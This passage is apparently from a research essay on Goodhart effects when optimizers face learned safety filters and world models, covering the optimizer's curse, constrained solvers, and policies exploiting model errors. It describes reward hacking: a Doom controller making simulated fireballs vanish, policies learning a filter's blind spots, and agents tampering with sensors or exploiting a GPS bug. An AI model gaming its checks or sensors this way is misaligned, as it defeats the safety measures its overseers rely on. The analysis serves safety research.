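*Regressional* effects occur because selecting for a proxy also selects for the error in it. Suppose a planner compares many routes past a pillar, and each estimated clearance contains some random error. The highest estimates are high partly because the real clearance is large and partly because the error happens to be positive, so the true clearance on those routes is lower on average than the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency*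 (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variety to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high estimate.

*Extremal* effects occur when selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose a robot's true braking distance in metres is v²/4, where v is its speed in metres per second, and an engineer fits the straight line v − 0.75 to tests at 1 and 3 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, the line predicts 5.25 metres, but the robot needs 9. Another cause is a change in the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design range. If a drone may fly only when the measured wind is below a limit, such a gauge overstates the margin in the strongest winds.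 The cart whose camera failed in the glare near the line is a similar case.

*Causal* effects occur when acting on a proxy breaks the link that made it informative. Suppose a warehouse's records show short braking distances on slow trips, partly because careful operators both drove slowly and loaded lightly. If a program learns from these records to estimate braking distance from speed alone, a planner can improve the estimated margin by slowing down, even with a heavy load. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may reward length, and optimizing the score then produces longer answers that are no better.

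*Adversarial* effects involve another agent with its own goals. A contractor who earns money for every route that passes the check could learn where the estimator reads too high and propose routes through those places. In an extreme case, the machine itself is the agent and interferes with its own sensors.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. The second objection has some force for safety constraints, as a numerical example shows.

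### Maximizing a margin and meeting a threshold

Optimization pushes a proxy objective towards its extreme, but it pushes a constrained estimate no further than its threshold. If a planner can save time by giving up estimated margin, it will do so until no margin is left above the threshold, and the constraint is then said to bind. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016), on engineering design, notes that the best solution usually lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. The errors that matter are therefore those at the boundary. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) calls an error optimistic if the learned constraint is more lenient than the real one. Such an error can make an infeasible decision look acceptable.

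The figures in this example are invented, and the percentages come from textbook formulas for the normal distribution. Across all the plans a planner might consider, the true margin is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error in the estimated margin is independent of the true margin and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter accepts any plan whose estimated margin is at least zero.

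A plan drawn at random from those that pass is unsafe with probability arctan(1/2)/π, or about 15 percent. Most of these plans have enough estimated margin that a moderate error doesn't make them unsafe. But a planner that optimizes until the constraint binds returns a plan with an estimated margin of zero. That plan's true margin is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it is unsafe 50 percent of the time.

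The filter can require a higher estimated margin. If the estimate is m, the true margin has mean 0.8m and standard deviation 0.89. The factor 0.8 is the share of the estimate's variance that comes from the true margin, 4/(4 + 1). If the filter requires an estimated margin of at least 1, a plan that just meets the requirement has a mean true margin of 0.8. This is 0.89 standard deviations above zero, so such a plan is unsafe about 19 percent of the time.

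| Required estimated margin | Random plan that passes: unsafe (%) | Plan exactly at the threshold: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 19 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

A test on randomly chosen plans would therefore understate the risk by a factor of three or four.

If a planner draws a thousand plans and picks the one with the highest estimated margin, that estimate will be about 7.2, while the true margin averages about 5.8. This overestimate of 1.4 is a regressional effect, but it is harmless because a plan with an estimate of 7.2 has less than a one in a billion chance of being unsafe. For plans at a threshold of zero, the error averages zero, so there is no regressional effect, yet half the plans are unsafe. They are dangerous because optimizing the objective has used up the spare margin that would have absorbed ordinary errors.

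Discounting the estimated margin m by Bayes' rule doesn't change which plans the filter accepts, because it replaces m with 0.8m, which is at least zero exactly when m is. The filter has to use the probability that the margin is negative instead of the average margin. To keep that probability at 5 percent for a plan at the threshold, it must require an estimated margin of at least 1.84.

The 50 percent also depends on which plans are available. If true margins average −3, so that most plans are dangerous, 75 percent of plans at the threshold are unsafe, compared with 25 percent if they average +3. The calculation assumes that a plan's appeal to the planner is unrelated to its error. If shortcuts tend to be riskier than they look, the unsafe share is higher, and only experiments can show how often real optimizers find such plans.

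The same problem arises in satellite design. In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) maximized the operating life of a telecommunications satellite launched together with another. They first treated every input as exactly known, then let 18 of them vary, including propellant loads and thruster efficiency, and estimated how often the optimized design would break each constraint. To make the design more reliable, they tightened the limits of the binding constraints and optimized again. A design exactly at a limit has no margin, so an unfavourable variation can break the limit even when the model's average prediction is right.

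### When the error has a heavy tail

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has mostly studied proxies that are maximized. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an independent discrepancy and keep only the options with the highest proxy values. They find that how raising the cut-off affects the goal depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

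If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation turns negative. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected options first rises, then falls back to what random choice would give. If both follow power laws, the proxy works very well when the discrepancy's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, but selection does harm when the discrepancy's tail is thicker.

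These theorems don't apply directly to a safety filter, because their proofs approximate integrals as the cut-off rises without limit, while a filter's cut-off c is fixed. A plan with an estimated margin of exactly c is unsafe if the estimate's error exceeds c, and the chance of this depends on how common errors of that size are compared with true margins near c. A new proof would have to bound that ratio at c itself.

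The tail still matters, because it determines whether a larger required margin helps. Take the same invented example, but let one estimate in a hundred be a glitch, with an error whose standard deviation is 10 instead of 1:

| Estimated margin at the threshold | Unsafe without glitches (%) | Unsafe with glitches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 6 | less than 0.001 | 3 |
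| 8 | less than 0.001 | 22 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 41 |

Raising the requirement from 4 to 10 makes a plan at the threshold about eighty times more likely to be unsafe. True margins of 10 are so rare that an estimate of 10 nearly always comes from a glitch. Because these glitches are normally distributed, the risk would fall again at much higher requirements. With a power-law error, the risk would approach 50 percent, the share of unsafe plans in the whole population, because a huge estimate would give almost no information about the true margin.

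El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independence in all but one of their results. The exception is a constructed worst case in which large errors are most common when the goal is very low, and selecting on the proxy makes the average goal fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and distinguish four outcomes as the cut-off rises:

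- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the average goal falls to its minimum.

They prove that when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign whether or not the two are correlated. Applying this case to a threshold needs no new proof, because a standard formula gives the distribution of the true margin at any fixed estimate. In the original example without glitches, half of the plans at a threshold of zero are unsafe whatever the covariance between margin and error. At a required margin of 1, 19 percent are unsafe if margin and error are independent, 16 percent if their covariance is −1, and 14 percent if it is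 +1.

The example of the strong outcome has a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for the proxy then mostly selects for the discrepancy, and the goal falls to zero. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the effect is. The goal in this example is never negative, so it has no unsafe values. A version for safety would need a margin that can be negative and a new calculation at a finite threshold. The mechanism is still plausible, because a sensor that fails close to obstacles also makes its largest errors where the true margin is small.

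Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong outcome is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the favourable outcomes require narrow conditions and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The breaking point is easier to locate when a constraint binds, because the engineer chose the threshold and therefore knows the estimated margin at which the system will operate and can measure errors there. But many states share that estimated margin, and the objective determines which of them the system visits.

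*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) includes the objective in its analysis. It studies a procedure that draws N candidates, discards those that fail a learned safety check, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe candidate that passes the check. It compares the upper tails of the *reward* distributions for safe and unsafe candidates that pass.

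Another invented example shows why this tail matters. Suppose 99 percent of the plans that pass are safe. A safe plan's reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), and an unsafe plan's with probability e^(−t/2), perhaps because cutting corners saves time. A passing plan picked at random is unsafe 1 percent of the time. The highest-reward plan out of 100 passing plans is unsafe about 8 percent of the time, out of 10,000 about 55 percent, and out of a million about 98 percent. The threshold and the estimator stay the same, but with more search the planner is more likely to choose an unsafe plan, because unsafe plans' rewards have the heavier tail.

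### An explanation from reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier, geometric account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that learn to maximize a proxy for the true reward. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a convex shape with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

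Training on a proxy starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy. Moving in that direction may reduce the true reward. This can happen again at each new face, so more optimization makes a decline more likely.

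Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. They also derived a stopping rule for cases where the angle between the two rewards is known to be at most θ. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest possible gain. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but stopping early lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

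*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an expected proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that if the agent's capability is sufficiently limited, a suitable proxy with far less information can still improve on present performance. Both results, like the tail theorems, concern maximization.

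Part of the geometry carries over to constraints. In reinforcement learning, a safety constraint is often a limit on expected total cost, which is a flat cut through the shape, and an error in the estimated cost tilts the cut. If the true and estimated cuts meet at a point p and differ by an angle θ, a policy on the estimated cut at distance d from p can be up to d·sin θ on the unsafe side of the true one. With θ = 10 degrees and d = 5, that is 0.87. A strong objective tends to push the policy to a corner of the permitted region, which may be far from p, so even a small tilt can lead to a large violation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key factor in constraint violations during training.

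The stopping rule would need a new proof for a constrained planner, because it is optimal only if training increases the proxy with diminishing gains. A constrained planner optimizes a different objective and may lower the estimated margin as it does so. A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a barrier function's guarantee. Expected cost averages over time and over runs, so a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally leave the safe set.

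### When the error has a bound

If the estimated margin really never exceeds the true one by more than ε and the filter subtracts ε, as with the worst-case margins described earlier, every plan that passes is still safe, no matter how many plans the planner compared or how it chose among them. Even maximizing a proxy does limited harm if its error never exceeds ε in either direction, because the chosen option's true value is at most 2ε below the best available.

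This is a good argument against the Goodhart label. With a sufficient margin there is no Goodhart effect on safety, only a loss of performance, and engineers have methods for reducing that loss. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) notes that the loss depends heavily on how efficiently a method uses data. Sapin and colleagues found that limiting each constraint's probability of failure directly, instead of adding predefined safety margins, reduced the loss of performance by 66 percent while still meeting the constraints with high probability.

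The label still usefully describes one way the bound itself can fail. The engineer in the earlier example estimated braking distance as v − 0.75. At speeds between 1 and 3 metres per second, this formula never gives less than the true distance, so thorough tests in that range would suggest that ε can be zero. If a planner designed to minimise travel time then drives the robot at 6 metres per second, the robot stops 3.75 metres past the predicted point.

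## Whether optimization selects for errors in the estimate

The planner in the braking example drove into the region where the formula failed because speed shortened the trip. Nobody had built it to look for mistakes. The worry is that this happens as a rule, so that search and training favour exactly those unsafe plans that the estimate shows as safe. The argument has five premises:

1. The estimate contains false-safe errors, meaning that it shows some unsafe plans as safe.
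2. The optimizer can reach these plans.
3. They pay better than the safe plans.
4. The search is wide enough to find them, or training gets a signal that leads towards them.
5. Nothing in the objective penalizes the harm itself.

If the filter subtracts a margin that bounds the estimation error, it rejects every unsafe plan, so the optimizer cannot select one. This objection is decisive when the bound holds in every state the optimizer can reach, but few learned components have such a bound.

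A planner that considers only small changes to familiar behaviour will rarely encounter the estimate's errors, because it mostly stays in the region where the estimate is accurate. *Back on Track* (2026), which corrects a robot's policy during operation, relies on this. Its planner samples candidate actions around the one the existing policy proposes, because implausible actions take the world model away from its training data and "yield exploitable prediction errors". The candidates can't be too similar, though, or none of them will correct the robot's mistake.

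A plan that looks safer than it is may also be slow or expensive, and then an optimizer will not prefer it. Safety constraints usually lower the best score a plan can achieve, so some plans that violate them must score higher than any safe plan. But the unsafe plans that the estimator judges to be safe may not be among them.

A broader search is also more likely to find errors in the estimate. A planner that compares ten routes has few chances to find a rare error. Training can find errors without searching as broadly because it improves step by step in whatever direction raises the score, but the score doesn't guide it toward an isolated error whose neighbours all fail the check.

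Many harms also lower the optimizer's score on its own objective. A robot that crashes doesn't reach its goal, so a planner that predicts the crash will avoid it even without a filter. This protection disappears when the planner and the filter use the same model, because an error in that model can make both miss the crash.

### How the risk grows with the search

An example with invented figures shows how the rewards of unsafe plans affect the risk of choosing one. Of all candidate plans, 10 percent are unsafe, and every unsafe plan has a higher reward than every safe one. The estimator passes 2 percent of the unsafe plans and all the safe ones, and its errors are independent. Each candidate then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of being both unsafe and accepted. A planner that picks the highest-reward accepted plan out of n candidates returns an unsafe plan whenever at least one unsafe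 candidate is accepted, so its risk is 1 − 0.998^n.

| Candidates compared | Unsafe choice if unsafe plans pay more (%) | Unsafe choice if payoff is unrelated to safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 0.22 |

In the right-hand column, the highest-scoring accepted plan is as likely to be unsafe as a random accepted plan, with a probability of 0.002/0.902, or about 0.2%, so a wider search adds no risk in this case.

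Every row uses the same estimator, which would miss 2 percent of unsafe plans in a test on random plans. Keeping the risk at 1 percent with 1,000 candidates, when unsafe plans have higher rewards, would require an estimator that misses only about one unsafe plan in 10,000.

Whether the errors are independent also matters a great deal. Suppose instead that fog makes the estimator rate every unsafe plan as safe in 2 percent of scenes, and that it catches every unsafe plan in the rest. It still misses 2 percent of unsafe plans overall, but the planner makes an unsafe choice in at most 2 percent of scenes, however many candidates it compares. Real errors are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, since routes through the same patch of glare share the same error. A policy that can choose its scenes is a bigger problem, because training could lead it to enter fog more often.

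### The optimizer's curse

Selection can make estimation errors harmful even when they average zero and are unrelated to anything else. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them.

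If three equally good options have estimates with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such options, it is too high by about 3.2. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54, instead of the 0.22 reported in their original paper. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

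This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it applies directly only where the optimizer ranks options by the faulty estimate. An error in an option's favor then raises its rank by itself, so the premise that errors are rewarded is automatically true. A planner behind a safety filter ranks plans by something else, such as travel time. An error in the estimated safety margin can get a plan past the filter but doesn't improve its rank.

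The curse applies directly in two of the four places where selection can happen. One is a policy that trains inside a learned model, because it ranks behaviour by the model's predicted reward. The other is a latent safety filter, because it ranks actions by its own predicted safety. A planner that chooses among accepted plans, or a policy that trains behind a filter, is at special risk only if payoff and error are correlated.

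### Choosing among accepted plans

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* tested whether payoff and error are correlated in three engineering tasks. A methane reactor had to produce enough benzene, a chemical plant had to deliver a minimum product flow, and a design for Hanoi's water network had to maintain pressure at every junction. A simulator could check any design, but the solver searched for the best design using a learned constraint. The researchers added a conformal margin that covered about 90 percent of random designs.

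The margin hardly helped. The share of the solver's designs that broke the real constraint stayed at 49 percent for the reactor, and fell from 37 to 35 percent for the plant and from 51 to 49 percent for the water network. In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin led to more violations. The margin moves the boundary of the permitted region, and the solver then picks the best design on the new boundary.

A binding constraint would explain some of this. To find out whether the solver also favoured optimistic errors, the researchers compared its designs for the reactor and the plant with random designs that lay equally close to the boundary. In almost all of the 30 runs, the margin covered fewer of the solver's designs than of the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17 percent of the solver's designs. So among designs near the boundary, the solver favoured those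 with large optimistic errors.

The paper also gives a small example in which this happens without any search for errors. A design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and it is feasible if u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint requires only v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. Suppose calibration sets the margin at 0.9, which covers the 90 percent of random designs with u ≤ 0.9. The constraint becomes v ≤ 0.1. A solver that maximizes both numbers returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is infeasible. A solver that maximizes v and minimizes u returns u = 0 and v = 0.1, which is feasible. The failure rate is 100 percent for the first objective and zero for the second, with the same constraint and margin.

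Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones, as statisticians often do to correct for a change in the data, doesn't work here because there are no such cases. Both solvers return designs on the line v = 0.1, and a random design has zero probability of landing exactly on that line.

In the experiments, lowering the permitted miss rate from 10 to 1 percent protected the designs when the learned constraint was a formula, but the solver's objective values worsened by 20 to 26 percent. When the learned constraint was a neural network, coverage still fell short of its target.

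The paper's remedy is to calibrate on the designs that the solver returns. After fixing a margin, the researchers solve 300 new problems and certify the margin if at most 19 of the resulting designs fail, which supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 12 percent. They checked 22 certified margins on further problems, and none failed more than 5 percent of the time. The 8 rejected margins they checked failed 13 to 20 percent of the time. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certificate covers one solver and one distribution of problems, so anyone who installs a stronger solver has to repeat the certification.

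Wider search is cheaper to allow for when the error is only sampling noise. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) estimates from random scenarios how often each of N candidate decisions would be feasible. Since the best-looking candidate may have been lucky, the method raises the required success rate before choosing. With the standard bound, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with an allowance for N comparisons, the increase is

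√( ln(N/δ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of scenarios and δ is the permitted chance of error. For a million scenarios and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.16 percentage points for 10 candidates and 0.29 for a million candidates. The scenarios must come from the real distribution, however, and the candidates must not depend on them. An estimator that misreads glare does so in every scenario, and no number of scenarios will average that away.

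### Training inside a learned model

The best-known example of a policy that exploits its model comes from the computer game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are.

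| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

In early experiments, training produced a controller whose movements kept the model's monsters from firing during some games, or made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say the controller could read the model's internal memory, which made it easier for training to find ways to manipulate the model.

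The most striking rows of the table are weaker evidence of selection than they look. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model don't fire whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a near-perfect score, so training has nothing to select, and the controller fails in the real game because it has never had to dodge anything. Selection requires a model in which only some behaviour triggers the error. The disappearing fireballs meet this condition, and the row for a temperature of 1, where the score falls by 24 percent in the real game, may meet it too.

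At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model. The extra randomness made the model harder than the game and made tricks that exploited the model's errors less reliable. But Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by comparing scores in the real game, and designers of a dangerous machine would want to know the right setting before running it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model is nearly always exploitable, meaning that some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. If policies can vary continuously, any model that distinguishes between policies but doesn't match their real order exactly must reverse at least one pair. This remains true if the designer considers only near-optimal policies.

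The theorem doesn't show that training will find a reversal, or that any reversal is large. The same paper therefore asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose a reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality for any state and action. No such reversal exists as long as the planner's effective horizon is at most

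H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. A single completely wrong prediction, such as the car that reappears somewhere safe, makes δ equal to 1 and reduces the horizon to 2 steps. These are worst cases. A model's errors may do no harm if they occur only in places the policy never visits.

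Optimizing against a learned model doesn't always exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by adjusting actions to maximize the reward that a learned model predicts, which should make it vulnerable to exploitation. On a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns stayed close in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the short planning horizon prevented exploitation, and that replanning at every step may have helped to compensate for errors. This is a useful but small counterexample. It measures total reward on a task with no safety constraint, and a small average gap could still hide a rare dangerous error.

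Several projects from 2026 train vision-language-action models inside learned video models, because practice on real robots is slow and risky. Their designers assume that exploitation will occur:

- According to *VLAW* (2026), training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, which makes world models over-optimistic. It adds recordings of the policy's real attempts, including failures.
- *WoVR* (2026) warns that imagined successes reward a policy for exploiting the model's errors instead of making progress.
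- *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) points out that a policy makes different mistakes as it improves and so tests the model in new places. It retrains the model on each new version's attempts.
- *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the reward for each group of actions by a score that estimates how far the predicted images are hallucinated.

WoVR reports higher success rates in simulation and on real robots. These results support using the method to train robots, but they don't show how many of the earlier failures came from exploitation or whether any were dangerous.

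Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, faces the same problem without the chance to correct it by trial and error. A learner that can try actions will eventually discover that a prediction was wrong, but an offline learner's policy may come to rely on actions that nobody recorded. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes this shift, which optimization causes, from changes in the environment that happen by themselves. It also notes that a model whose confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans it selects. Similarly, the margin in the engineering designs was right for random designs but wrong for the ones the solver chose.

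Errors can do harm without any optimizer having selected them, so the term "exploitation" can be applied too broadly. Investigators traced the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian to a misclassified collision followed by a programmed manoeuvre. Nothing in their account suggests that a search had found the error and favoured it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) counts the accident among the consequences of model exploitation, but accidents of this kind don't support the selection argument.

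### When the filter does the maximizing

A latent safety filter contains its own optimizer, because it rates a state by the safest future it can find from there. If no action is safe, the filter should rate the state as unrecoverable, but overestimating the safety of a single action is enough to make the state look recoverable.

Suppose ten actions all lead to a true margin of −1, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single action looks safe 16 percent of the time. At least one of the ten looks safe 82 percent of the time, and the filter then selects it. In practice the errors are correlated, which lowers this probability, but there are many more action sequences to choose from. The simulated car that Seo and colleagues used had only three turning rates, which give 43 million possible sequences over 16 steps.

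For the car, Seo and colleagues trained the safety value with Double DQN, which uses one network to choose the action and another to score it. This reduces the optimizer's curse when the two networks make different errors. But both networks learn from the same imagined futures here, so if the world model wrongly predicts that an action is safe, both will tend to overrate it.

Seo and colleagues' experiment with the stack of blocks suggests that the filter's choices lead to unfamiliar situations. They recorded the world model's average error along the robot's actual path. The error was 59 without a filter and 60 with an ordinary latent filter, so the ordinary filter's interventions did not keep the robot where the model was accurate. With a filter that counted unfamiliar predictions as failures, the error was 43. The experiment doesn't isolate maximization as the cause, because the stricter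 filter also intervenes at different times. A cleaner test would compare the estimation error for the action the filter selects with the error for other actions available in the same state.

### Pessimism and its price

The usual response to exploitation is *pessimism*, which means treating an uncertain prediction as a bad one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two versions, one that penalizes the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain and one that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. MOReL, a method from 2020, uses an extreme form of the penalty, ending a simulated run as soon as it reaches an uncertain transition.

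The results from the block task show that much depends on how the method identifies what to be pessimistic about. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failure (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative training, COMBO | 41 | 12 | 55 |
| Conservative training, CQL | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30 | 1 | 7 |
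| Threshold on disagreement between networks | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Threshold on total uncertainty, including noise | 18 | 28 | 51 |

CQL and COMBO, two methods from offline reinforcement learning, lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions during training without measuring uncertainty separately. The COMBO version replaced more than half of the robot's actions and prevented no failures overall. The two thresholds prevented more failures than anything else in the table but also replaced many more actions than the ordinary filter. Penalizing ordinary noise as well as ignorance avoided only two more failures per hundred runs and caused twenty more runs to end without a result.

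Pessimism works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, all the networks made the same wrong prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that the COMBO paper found explicit uncertainty estimates unreliable enough to hurt performance in some settings.

A penalty also relies on an estimate, and the optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate too. In the earlier calculation, suppose an uncertainty check catches nine out of ten of the unsafe plans that the estimator misses. The risk with 1,000 candidates drops from 86 to 18 percent. With 10,000 candidates it returns to 86 percent, and the remaining errors are those to which the model assigns low uncertainty. The check greatly reduces the risk at a fixed search size, but searching ten times as many candidates cancels that benefit if errors are independent and unsafe plans score higher than safe ones.

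Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model instead, because pessimism keeps a policy away from places where it might do well. Their method, RENEW, collects judgements about which of two runs predicted by the model is more physically plausible, concentrating on places where several copies of the model give different predictions. The judgements have to be about realism because someone judging task performance may prefer a run that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

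In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgements raised the share of correct predictions from 88 to 97 percent. In 20-by-20 mazes, the share rose from 88 to 95 percent. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied the judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't test whether a planner would still find the remaining errors. The method looks for errors where the copies disagree, so, like pessimism, it misses errors on which they agree.

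### Training behind a filter

A policy trained with a safety filter in place gets its reward from the actions the filter lets through. If the filter allows one fast but unsafe action but blocks a similar one, the policy gets more reward from the allowed action. Training then makes that action more frequent, even if no one intends the policy to evade the filter.

Persistent errors are especially dangerous under optimization. Suppose a warehouse has 50 unsafe shortcuts, and the filter always blocks 49 of them and always allows one. A robot that tries shortcuts at random gets through on 2 percent of its attempts. If training rewards only speed, the robot will learn to take the allowed shortcut every time. The filter's error rate across shortcuts is still 2 percent, but nearly every trip is now unsafe.

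The best protection is a training environment in which the harm occurs. If taking the shortcut causes a collision that ends the run, the policy learns to avoid the shortcut even though the filter allows it. A policy trained inside the filter's own world model doesn't learn this, because the model predicts a safe passage. Training outside that model corrects the policy only for harms that occur often enough during training and lower the reward.

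There is little direct evidence on whether optimization selects for errors in the estimate. Seo and colleagues trained their block-pulling policy before they attached the filter, so it couldn't learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. On a real arm, they replayed the actions from 50 recorded failures, which couldn't adapt to the filter either. The closest result is from the work on constrained reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, which identified underestimated costs as a key factor in safety violations during training. But there the learned cost is used to limit an average over time, not to check each action.

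All five premises were true together in the engineering design tasks. The learned constraint had optimistic errors, the solver reached designs with those errors, those designs had better objective values, and the objective did not account for real violations. But each design consisted of five or eight exactly known numbers, and the tasks had no sensors and no state to estimate. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the model had errors that the controller could reach, and the training signal was informative, but the controller was maximizing survival itself, so it had no separate reward for taking risks. Seo and colleagues showed that a filter's errors are common and that unfamiliar predictions contribute to failures, but their policy had never trained against the filter.

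Researchers could test this on a robot by training one policy behind a latent filter and another without it, rewarding both for speed, and then running each behind the same filter. If training selects for the filter's errors, the filter should miss a larger share of unsafe actions from the policy trained behind it than from the other policy. No one seems to have published this experiment yet.

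## Systems that can change what their sensors report

The cart could enter or avoid the glare that spoiled its readings, but it did not cause the glare. Many machines can also change their own sensing, for example by splashing mud on a lens, moving a lamp or pulling out a cable. The estimation error then depends on what the machine does as well as where it is.

Suppose the cart can smudge its lens by brushing against a curtain, and the smudge makes the camera overestimate the distance to the line. The cart can then raise its estimated margin either by backing away from the line or by touching the curtain. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) draws a similar distinction for faults in general. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the underlying quantity and can affect whatever depends on it. In the paper's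 model, nothing depends on the recorded value, but in a control loop the next action depends on it, so a false reading can change the world one step later.

### Three ways to affect a sensor

A robot that drives fast over a wet field may get mud on its camera. It drives fast to save time, and the worse readings are a side effect.

A robot that stops to wipe its lens changes its sensing on purpose, because a clearer image will help it choose later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) accepts many changes in sensing as normal. For example, designers expect a camera's view of a room to change whenever the robot turns its head. The paper calls a change tampering only if it takes the relationship between the world and the observation outside the range the designers intended.

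In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Stopping earns the car a reward only because the GPS reading is false.

A robot with perfect sensors that it could not alter would still drive fast, but it would have no reason to wipe a lens or exploit a GPS bug. Wiping the lens helps the robot by improving its later decisions, whereas it gains from exploiting the bug even if every later decision gets worse.

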